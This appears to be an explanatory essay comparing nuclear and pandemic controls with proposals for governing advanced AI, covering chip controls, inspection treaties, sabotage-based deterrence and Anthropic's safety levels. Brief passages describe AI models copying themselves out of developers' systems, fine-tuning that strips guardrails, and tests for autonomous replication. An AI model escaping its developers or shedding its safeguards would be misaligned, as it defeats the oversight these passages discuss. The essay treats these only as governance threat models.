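# Which features of nuclear and pandemic risk transfer to advanced AI

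## What is being compared: bombs, pathogens and advanced AI

Governments, AI developers and scholars often compare advanced AI with nuclear weapons and with the pathogens that cause pandemics. Many of them also propose borrowing controls from those two fields, such as international inspections, lists of dangerous items, or review of risky experiments before they begin. Each control depends on the properties of what it regulates. Inspectors can account for plutonium because it is rare, heavy and radioactive, but AI may have no equivalent. Judging these proposals therefore requires some knowledge of how all three dangers work.

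### How each danger works

A nuclear weapon works by fission. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which split further nuclei. This chain reaction runs through dozens of generations in about a millionth of a second. Uranium or plutonium that can sustain it in a weapon is called fissile material, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. Only about 0.7 per cent of mined uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction. To raise that share, a state needs an enrichment plant, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas to separate the slightly lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as the fuel burns, and a reprocessing plant then has to dissolve the spent fuel to extract the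 plutonium.

A bomb needs only a small amount of nuclear material, but that material is hard to get. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, assumes that a state could make a bomb from 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. It calls each of these amounts a "significant quantity". The general principles of bomb design have been public for decades, so the material is the main obstacle. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) states that there can be no bomb without enrichment or reprocessing. An explosion also uses up the material, so a second bomb needs a new supply of uranium or plutonium, which a stolen blueprint does not provide.

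Pathogens, the microbes that cause disease, reproduce themselves. A virus, for example, is a set of genetic instructions in a protein shell. When it enters a cell, the cell's machinery copies it, and the copies infect other cells and then other people. Epidemiologists describe the spread by the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one. If the number is two and each round of infection takes five days, a single case leads to 1,024 new infections in the tenth round, fifty days later, and about a million in the twentieth. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid each other.

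Few pathogens can cause a pandemic. Anthrax kills readily but hardly ever passes from person to person, and most viruses that pass easily cause only mild illness. A pandemic needs a microbe that spreads well among people who have little immunity to it. The amount of such a microbe that someone holds matters very little, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a sample too small to see. Laboratories can make some viruses without a sample. In 2002, researchers in New York State built live poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. Unlike nuclear explosions, pandemics can also start without human intention, when an animal virus adapts to people.

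Developers build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time, using specialised chips, data and algorithms. The chips supply compute, the computing power needed to train and run the model. The data are mostly text, along with images and computer code. The algorithms are the methods that turn the data into a working system. The model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random values. During training, the developer's software feeds it text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts well enough to write, translate and program. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, human ratings and tasks that a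 computer can mark, and also train it to refuse dangerous requests.

Engineers count the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb for the first and longest stage is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens thus needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes thousands of advanced chips weeks or months. Running the finished model (inference) takes far less compute. Each token requires about two FLOP per weight, so this model could produce some 30 trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as training.

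Training produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, the file in this example takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has it can alter the model, or run it on far fewer chips than its maker needed to train it. Klyman and Piliero note that a little extra training, called fine-tuning, cheaply removes a model's guardrails. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and they cannot recall the copies afterwards. A competitor without the file can still train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This method, called distillation, passes on some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost.

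Building a frontier model is somewhat like building a bomb, since both require scarce industrial equipment. Once built, the model is somewhat like a pathogen, since copying it costs almost nothing. Both comparisons are inexact, because chips are ordinary commercial goods with many harmless uses, and a file of weights, unlike a virus, does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips.

### How the comparison became common

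Scholars were drawing lessons for AI from nuclear weapons well before the comparison reached a wide audience in May 2023. In 2015 the researcher Katja Grace studied how the physicist Leo Szilard had tried to keep fission research secret in the 1930s, and asked what AI researchers could learn from it. On 22 May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Under their proposal, projects above some threshold of capability or compute would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Projects below the threshold would need no licence. They named nuclear energy and synthetic biology as earlier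 technologies with which society could not simply wait for harm and then react.

The most quoted version came eight days later, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that AI researchers needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed. In the same period, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA.

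US officials then used the same history for a different purpose. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made AI its top recommendation. The commission wanted Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. On 28 February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called for a "Manhattan Project 2" in AI, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. He was speaking at the laboratory, which began as part of the original project. In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up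 science with AI, in an executive order that described the effort needed as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

These officials were asking for speed, whereas OpenAI's leaders had asked for inspectors. People who agree that AI resembles the bomb can evidently still disagree about what to do, since one may have in mind the race of 1942 and another the safeguards that came later. Academics draw on the comparison in equally varied ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Some study the first years after the discovery of fission, and others study the strategy of rival powers, treaties and international agencies, or the safety rules for power plants. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, September 2026) says the nuclear comparison appears to have prevailed over more than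 fifty others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials.

Guterres returned to the subject on 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. He urged countries to develop a global framework for AI risk within a year and to back it with independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and outside evaluation of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. His nuclear comparison this time was to the regulated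 power industry rather than to weapons.

### Size of harm, source of harm, and institutions

People who liken AI to nuclear weapons or pandemics may be comparing the size of the harm, how the harm arises, or the institutions that manage it. They often switch between these without saying so. The May 2023 statement compares only size, and strictly speaking it compares only the priority the risks should get. In the accompanying press release, Hendrycks went further and said that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort. Hatz finds that scholars, too, often base the nuclear comparison on the size of the possible harm.

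For AI, that magnitude is a forecast. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what a nuclear weapon does to a city, and the 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people. One difference Klyman and Piliero list is that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. The forecast may well be right, but even a correct estimate of how many people could die doesn't show how an inspector might prevent those deaths.

AI could cause harm in several ways, and writers who compare it with the bomb often have only one of them in mind. Gibbons points out that a company chief who releases a model is not launching a weapon, and that the damage comes later, when other people use the model maliciously. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares AI to nuclear winter, the slow and uncertain chain of effects on climate and food that could follow a nuclear war. Its examples are disinformation,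 polarisation and the loss of a shared sense of what is real. In Barbados, Guterres spoke of systems that behave in ways their developers did not always expect. A control that suits one of these harms may do nothing about another. For example, strict security can keep a model's weights from a terrorist, but it offers no protection if the model misbehaves on its owner's servers.

Nuclear war and pandemics are both among the worst things that could happen, but the world manages them through quite different institutions. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites and take measurements. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, has no agency to inspect or enforce it, as Klyman and Piliero observe. Politics explains part of that difference, and so does the material. An inspector can learn something by weighing plutonium, but the weight of a bacterial culture that will double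 within the hour means very little. So even if AI could be as deadly as nuclear war, it would need nuclear-style inspectors only if it also shared the features that make nuclear inspection work. Institutions built for smaller risks may also be useful models. Airliners could not end civilisation, yet the way governments certify them might suit AI well.

### Five features and three verdicts

The missing step is to ask which features of nuclear material or of pathogens make the existing controls work, and whether AI shares them. Five features carry most of the weight:

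- Detectability is the degree to which an outsider can find and measure the ingredients that a danger requires.
- Speed of spread is the time and expense it takes for a dangerous capability to pass from its first holder to many others.
- Attribution is the ability to establish who caused a harmful event, with enough confidence to act on it.
- A threshold is a measurable point below which an activity can go on freely and above which serious danger begins.
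- Verifiability is the degree to which one party can check that another is keeping to a rule or agreement.

Detectability and verifiability overlap, but a facility can be detectable even when its use is hard to verify. For example, a satellite may reveal a building full of chips without showing whether its owner is breaking a promise about what to train on them.

A feature *transfers* if the control that relies on it would work for AI for the same reason that it works for bombs or pathogens. It *transfers with changes* if AI lacks the feature but has a substitute that does the same job. Otherwise it *fails*. For example, radiation detectors at ports can reveal smuggled plutonium because plutonium gives off neutrons and gamma rays. AI chips give off neither, so the detectors cannot find smuggled chips and the feature does not transfer unchanged. If officials could find the chips through sales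 records or electricity use, the feature would transfer with changes. A proposed substitute does not count unless it works in practice.

The verdicts apply to one control at a time, because bombs and pathogens are often at opposite extremes. Nuclear controls rely on the years a state needs to build an enrichment plant, while epidemic controls are designed for a danger that doubles within days. AI could resemble one and not the other, so a feature that does not transfer from nuclear controls may still transfer from biological ones. The same three verdicts can also be applied to whole institutions. Three have attracted the most interest as models for AI: nuclear safeguards inspection, the US list of "select agents" (pathogens and toxins that only registered laboratories may hold), and the review of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new or enhanced properties.

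## The case for carrying over nuclear and biological controls

People who want nuclear-style controls for AI usually base their case on chips, while people who want biological ones base it on the finished model. They argue that AI shares the features that particular controls depend on, and hardly any of them think it is just like a bomb or a virus.

### Chips in the place of fissile material

The nuclear argument begins with what an AI developer needs: data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) ask which of these a government could control. Others can copy data and algorithms for almost nothing once they are public. Skill is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a government can do to the people who have it. Compute is easier to control because it depends on chips, which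 are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Officials can count chips and look up how fast they run, and very few companies can make the advanced ones. A large cluster is also hard to hide because it draws as much power as tens of thousands of households.

A count of chips also limits what their owner can train. The length of a training run is roughly

training time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved).

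A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would take a little over six months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips averaged 30 per cent of that speed. Nuclear analysts do a similar calculation for enrichment plants, using the number of centrifuges to work out the "breakout time", the least time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

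The chip industry is more concentrated than the nuclear one. When Sastry and colleagues published in early 2024, Taiwan's TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depended on machines that only ASML of the Netherlands could supply. By comparison, each dual-use item that the main nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. AI chips also made up only roughly one in every 400,000 chips produced in 2022, so controls on them could leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

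This argument depends on developers needing the chips. The compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010, and models improve fairly predictably as compute grows. The most capable models have therefore needed enormous numbers of chips, but not every dangerous ability necessarily will. Sastry and colleagues accept that a small, specialised model could also be dangerous.

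They also compare AI with uranium stage by stage. Making chips from raw materials corresponds to mining, and training a model corresponds to enrichment. They add that, strictly, a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing and the material it processes is data. A data centre then corresponds to the enrichment plant.

The nuclear comparison is weaker after the enrichment stage. Inspectors can keep weighing enriched uranium after it leaves the plant, but a trained model is a file. Sastry and colleagues also see no obvious parallel in nuclear history to the release of model weights. Someone with moderate skill can use released weights without doing the training, whereas someone with a bomb design still has to enrich uranium. They take this as a reason to act before dangerous weights become widely available. They also expect chip controls to become less effective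 as hardware and algorithms improve, so the controls mainly provide time to build defences.

The United States has already tried to control chips worldwide. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published its "AI diffusion rule". It covered sales of the most powerful chips and storage of the weights of advanced AI models in every country, with almost no restrictions on a few close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before it took effect.

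### From counting chips to a treaty

A country can restrict its own sales alone, but an agreement between rivals also requires each side to check the other's compliance. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asks whether this would be harder for AI than the verification already achieved in arms control. Baker considers limits on training models with very large numbers of specialised chips. The checks would rely on mechanisms built into the chips, such as a tamper-evident log of what each chip has done.

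Nuclear controls have a fairly good record. Baker reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system has no known major failure, though few states are known to have tested it by cheating. Weaker systems did fail. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq came close to building a bomb by working in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. Governments then gave inspectors wider powers.

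Baker goes through the likely objections to AI inspection and finds a nuclear precedent for each. AI companies would fear losing their secrets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host opened the front of a missile and laid a soft cover over the warheads so inspectors could count them without learning their design. Inspections would cost money and interrupt work, though Baker roughly estimates that the cost would be below or close to what states accept for nuclear inspection. AI inspection has little law or custom behind it, but nuclear inspection began with none. The IAEA started with research reactors, moved on to all the nuclear sites a state declared, and gained wider powers to look for secret sites only in the 1990s.

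Baker calls this "qualified optimism", and it depends on two substantial conditions. Engineers must develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without revealing what runs on them, and states must set up a limited inspection system that they can extend later. Only then would the remaining obstacles be comparable to those arms control has handled before. When Baker wrote, the methods for checking chips were still in early research. The nuclear record therefore supports the political conclusion that states have accepted this much intrusion before, but it doesn't show whether the engineering will work. Baker also lists reasons nuclear inspection was easier. Negotiators had seen what the bomb could do, centrifuges release telltale particles, and nobody had to establish what software was doing.

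Inspecting hardware is appealing partly because inspecting models is even harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that other trained experts can confirm. Methods for reading a model's inner workings do not yet give conclusive evidence of that kind.

Baker's treaty needs willing members, and O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, suggests how to attract them. The title echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech offering to share civilian nuclear technology, which led to the founding of the IAEA. O'Keefe proposes a similar bargain. Member states would regulate their own frontier developers to prevent catastrophes, and would share the benefits of AI with poorer members, for example through cash or subsidised access to models. They would also deny non-members the chips,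 large-scale cloud computing and high-risk weights that could be used to undercut members. An international body would set standards and carry out inspections, and national governments would enforce the rules. Expulsion would be a serious penalty because the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain in 2024.

O'Keefe acknowledges several difficulties. Chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and nuclear inspection took decades to develop. Governments may go easy on their own military projects or national champions. China is trying to build a chip industry that needs no foreign help. Sharing chips or weights can also undermine efforts to restrict access to them, since a state that receives them may keep them after leaving the agreement.

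The nuclear argument, in all these versions, depends on five factual premises:

- Dangerous abilities come mainly from models that took a great deal of compute to train, and this stays true as algorithms improve.
- Advanced chips remain hard to make, so that no outsider builds a rival supply and large numbers of ordinary chips cannot replace them.
- Officials can find out where the chips are.
- Officials can also find out what the chips are doing, without exposing secrets that their owners would refuse to risk.
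- Weights stay with the developers that trained them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take a different lesson from the nuclear age. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect a voluntary halt to AI development to fail, because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that rivals had stopped. They also oppose the Manhattan Project for AI that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended. They argue that China could see the site from space and would not wait for the project to succeed.

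Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which they model on mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power refrains from attacking another because the victim could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state refrains from racing to superintelligence because rivals would wreck the project before it was finished. Rivals might begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or weights, then launch open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in this position, whether or not they recognise it.

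For the threat to deter anyone, rivals must learn of a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy now, since a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging service Slack would let a state spy on most AI companies. Sabotage must also remain easier than protection. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. This reasoning assumes that frontier training stays at a few large sites. A developer that could spread a training run across many small sites, or get the same result with far fewer chips, would be much harder to find and stop.

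The remaining assumptions are about judgement. Each state must believe that its rivals are ready to act, and must be rational enough to hold back. Attackers must be able to tell an attempt to build superintelligence from a data centre that only serves customers, and the victim must not answer sabotage with war. The paper recommends steps to make these conditions more likely, including agreed escalation ladders, data centres far from cities, and inspections. Deterrence therefore still requires verification, because states that cannot check one another's projects will have to guess which ones to attack.

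MAIM has less in common with mutual assured destruction than the name suggests, because nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that has already happened, while a state would have to sabotage an AI project because of what it might become. Two of the paper's precedents are preventive in this way: Stuxnet, the malicious program aimed at Iran's enrichment plant, and the attack on China's nuclear programme that the United States considered in the early 1960s but never carried out.

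The strategy has three parts: deterrence, non-proliferation, and economic and military competitiveness. Non-proliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, which deterrence may not restrain. Its central proposal is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming each buyer and would report every resale. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and would watch old ones being destroyed. Chips could also use signal delays to detect which country they were in, and shut down if it was the wrong one. To justify the focus on compute, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute used to train models and their scores on standard tests.

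They also want developers to guard their weights against terrorists and ideologically motivated staff, but they consider it implausible to keep out a superpower, and harmful to try. This fits the deterrence scheme, which depends on great powers being able to spy on each other and interfere. This limited security works only if it can stop terrorists without stopping states, and if states that steal weights don't then leak them.

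### The model as a pathogen

The chip argument is weakest for model weights because, like viruses, they are easy to copy. The biological argument starts from this similarity. Hendrycks and colleagues, who use biological comparisons as readily as nuclear ones, warn that weights capable of helping to make weapons of mass destruction could never be recalled once published. They propose an international ban, based on the Biological Weapons Convention, on publishing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist.

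A second similarity is the risk of escape. Laboratory workers have unknowingly carried viruses out of the building, and some AI researchers fear that a capable model could copy itself out of its developer's computers. Research in both fields can also create the danger it is meant to guard against. A virologist may make a virus more transmissible to learn which mutations to watch for. AI developers cannot avoid this problem, because they discover what a model can do only after training it. At the UK's AI safety summit in 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked its audience to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of gaining a dangerous new power, such as a rocket boost.

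Biologists manage these hazards by grading them. US laboratories follow four biosafety levels, from basic good practice for harmless microbes at level 1 to sealed laboratories and full-body suits for viruses such as Ebola at level 4. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with a set of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "modeled loosely" on them. The policy separated containment, which covers theft of the weights and escape during internal use, from deployment, which covers what users do with the model. The levels required the following when Anthropic introduced them:

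| Level | Models it covered | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | Nothing special |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of practical use | Regular tests for ASL-3 abilities, basic security for the weights, published model descriptions, rules for users |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or a low level of autonomy | Security that non-state thieves are unlikely to defeat and that would make theft costly even for states; no release if expert testers find a risk of catastrophic misuse |
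| ASL-4 and above | More serious dangers, still undefined | Anthropic to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model |

The levels had force because they came with a promise, which Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described as a commitment to pause training or delay release whenever the company's models advanced faster than its ability to meet the safety requirements for their level. The idea spread quickly, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, which then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

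The danger of an AI model is harder to grade than that of a microbe. A laboratory that orders a sample of Ebola knows what will arrive, and doctors know what the disease does. Anthropic had to infer its models' danger from tests. One of the original boundaries for ASL-3 was passing at least half of a set of tasks related to autonomous replication, where a pass meant succeeding in at least one attempt out of ten. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, objected in *Responsible Scaling* that such a score is difficult to translate into a level of risk to society. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

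Anthropic has loosened the biosafety model in stages. In October 2024 it redefined the levels as sets of safeguards and stopped using them as labels for the models themselves. It first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) still uses the levels as names for the safeguards on existing models. Anthropic also promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests, vetting of users who need an exemption, and security for the weights. But it no longer lists in advance the controls that future levels will require, because it found such lists "overly rigid". Instead, it asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low and publishes a report on the risks of its own models every three to six months.

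Anthropic has also dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. It reasons that if only careful developers stop, the careless ones set the pace. By May 2026 the policy had reached version 3.3, which revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has kept the principle that more dangerous models need stronger protection, but has given up the fixed ladder of requirements.

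Some biosecurity scholars want governments to oversee AI models trained on biological data. In August 2024 Doni Bloomfield, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues, several of them at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argued in *Science* that voluntary commitments were not enough for these models. They called for laws to keep the most advanced ones from contributing to large-scale dangers such as new pandemic pathogens. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues drew on the oversight of dual-use research, in which reviewers look for experiments whose results could do great harm if misused. They wanted evaluators to similarly check AI models for the few abilities that could help start a pandemic, and to do so before release, while safeguards can still make a difference.

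The biological argument requires AI to give someone who wants to make a pathogen real help beyond what textbooks and search engines already offer. Evaluators must be able to recognise a dangerous model before outsiders can use it and, to deal with theft and escape, before training is complete. The rules must also reach every developer that could build such a model, since one unguarded copy may be enough. Finally, weights must leak easily and be impossible to recall once leaked. This last premise weakens the case for controlling chips like uranium, because controls on the chips needed for training lose much of their value if weights leak easily.

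## The case against the comparison, and the case for borrowing selectively

Critics of the nuclear comparison think AI is more like electricity or aviation. They would rather have the bodies that already set standards for ordinary products cover AI too than build an IAEA for AI. Other scholars agree with the critics on most of the facts but still study nuclear history, more for ideas and warnings than for rules to copy.

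### Three differences from nuclear weapons

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study defence technology, give three reasons for rejecting the comparison. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the economy. Nuclear fission matters to governments mainly because of the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Most uses of AI are likely to be commercial, and many military ones, such as planning supplies, involve no weapon. Horowitz and Kahn accept that AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, though in June 2025 they were unsure whether this risk was real. They add that training more physicists also brings a country closer to such weapons, yet nobody regulates physics degrees like weapons.

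The comparison with degrees is weak, because a physicist takes years to train, while a model's owner can start another copy in minutes. The doubt about the risk still has some support. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, from the news site Transformer, notes that no one has yet carried out a biological attack with AI's help, so informed people disagree about how much to worry. The objection about general use is the strongest. The reply that AI chips are only a tiny share of all chips does not fully answer it, because most uses of AI chips are harmless too.

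The second reason concerns excludability, or how easily others can be kept from getting something. Horowitz and Kahn see nothing in AI that is as easy to withhold as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but they expect the dominance of today's few suppliers to be temporary, since Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up. Smugglers have already moved advanced Nvidia chips into China, and better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials", and a cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere.

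The two sides disagree less about chips than they seem to. Sastry and colleagues value chip controls mainly as a way to gain time. Horowitz and Kahn agree that export controls can delay competitors, and object only to the belief that controls can deny them the technology permanently. The two sides disagree about how long the delay will last and what anyone could do with it. Two years would be too short to negotiate and build the kind of inspection system Baker describes, but fifteen might be enough. Horowitz and Kahn also mention Ilya Sutskever's fear that adding more compute might stop producing breakthroughs, which would make chips less important. Models have kept improving quickly since then, but that alone does not show how much of the progress came from chips rather than better methods.

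Their third reason is that the strategic value of AI grows by degrees. A state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even one crude bomb changes how other states treat it. Horowitz and Kahn point to the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 on Iran's nuclear sites, which followed years of worry about a bomb that Iran did not yet have. An old machine gun, aircraft carrier or AI model has no such effect. They allow one exception, which is that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, though they call the concept "ambiguous and unproven". This exception is important because Hendrycks and colleagues designed their deterrence scheme specifically for superintelligence, so someone who expects superintelligence soon can accept everything Horowitz and Kahn say about today's AI and still support the scheme.

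Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, also doubts that AI will arrive with a single shock, or "Hiroshima moment." In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Panda suggests that AI may instead spread gradually, as electricity and aviation did. Even a real breakthrough could go unnoticed for a while, and nobody knows what evidence would reveal one. When American aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, analysts argued over what the samples meant, and President Truman apparently went on doubting for years that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

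### Software, and its release to the public

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis object on more physical grounds in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), a comment for the British think tank Chatham House. They note that nuclear materials give off signatures that inspectors can measure, so even a tiny trace may expose a secret programme. But AI is essentially software, and they consider it difficult and perhaps impossible to contain, especially as developers release more open-source models. They conclude that inspections like the IAEA's would not work for AI.

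Supporters of chip controls can reply that they want to inspect hardware, which is a physical object like a centrifuge. Afina and Lewis mention the supercomputers needed for training but say little about whether inspectors could use them. Afina and Lewis's argument is much stronger for finished models, because an inspector can count every chip in a building without knowing how many copies of a model file have left it.

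They also point out that a deep fear of nuclear war led governments to found the IAEA, and that in June 2023 there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. The political point has held up better than the claim about evidence, because research on dangerous capabilities has grown considerably since then. Governments accepted nuclear inspection after seeing two cities destroyed, and they have had no comparable reason to let foreign inspectors into their AI data centres.

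In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay quoted by Gibbons, Panda and Christopher LaRoche, a scholar of international relations, write that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of a usable, improvable and potentially transformative capability. The closest precedent may be Atoms for Peace, but under that programme governments shared reactors and training, not weapons. An AI company, by contrast, may put its most capable product on sale to millions of people within weeks of finishing it.

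Users can improve a model after release by adding tools or, if they have the weights, by training it further. A developer's pre-release tests therefore cover only the first version of what people will use. Nuclear safeguards are meant to detect when a state diverts material from a peaceful programme. They were never meant to deal with a product that users can improve and that companies distribute openly for profit.

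### Aviation, telecommunications and medicines

Horowitz and Kahn would govern AI mainly through existing institutions. Banking regulators could deal with AI in lending, and defence ministries could test it in weapons. For international rules, they look to bodies that manage technologies many countries already have, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the use of radio frequencies. They also cite the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. They worry that time officials spend on an IAEA for AI will be taken from more practical work.

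Afina and Lewis also like the FDA model. They suggest that companies release AI products in stages, with audits and risk assessments along the way. They would add an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. They also praise the International Telecommunication Union for revising its rules at regular conferences, an approach that would suit a technology that changes quickly.

These institutions work best when the people they regulate want to avoid the harm. An airline loses customers when its aircraft crash, so it has good reason to follow common safety standards. Aviation officials rarely have to search for a fleet that a government is hiding, but AI inspectors might have to find a secret training run. The critics' models are therefore most convincing for accidents and ordinary products, and least convincing for a race between hostile states.

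The FDA model would also be hard to apply to AI. The agency can learn fairly reliably from clinical trials what a drug does, and it can withdraw its approval if patients come to harm. An AI regulator would have no test as good as a clinical trial, and could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. The problem of public release that Panda and LaRoche describe remains even if we reject the nuclear comparison.

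### The objection to the biological comparison

These critics say little about pathogens, which copy themselves as easily as software and so might seem a better match. David Manheim, a researcher who works on both biological and AI risk, disagrees. Manheim (2024), in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, compares the two dangers on three points:

- Attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker can do damage. A pathogen attacks bodies, which change little and have evolved defences over millions of years. AI could do harm through computer networks, infrastructure, the economy, courts or politics, and few of these have proved robust.
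- Mitigation. Health services have long experience of fighting epidemics, laboratories have had decades to reduce accidents, and a treaty bans biological weapons. Responses to AI risk were still mostly theoretical when Manheim wrote, and probably occupied no more than a few thousand people.
- Standards. Doctors and laboratories know which diseases to report and to whom. In AI, nobody had settled what counted as an incident or who should receive the report.

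Only the first of these is about the nature of the danger. The other two describe how little people had done about AI by May 2024, and could equally be reasons to copy what biologists do. They are also somewhat out of date, since several governments now have laws for frontier developers.

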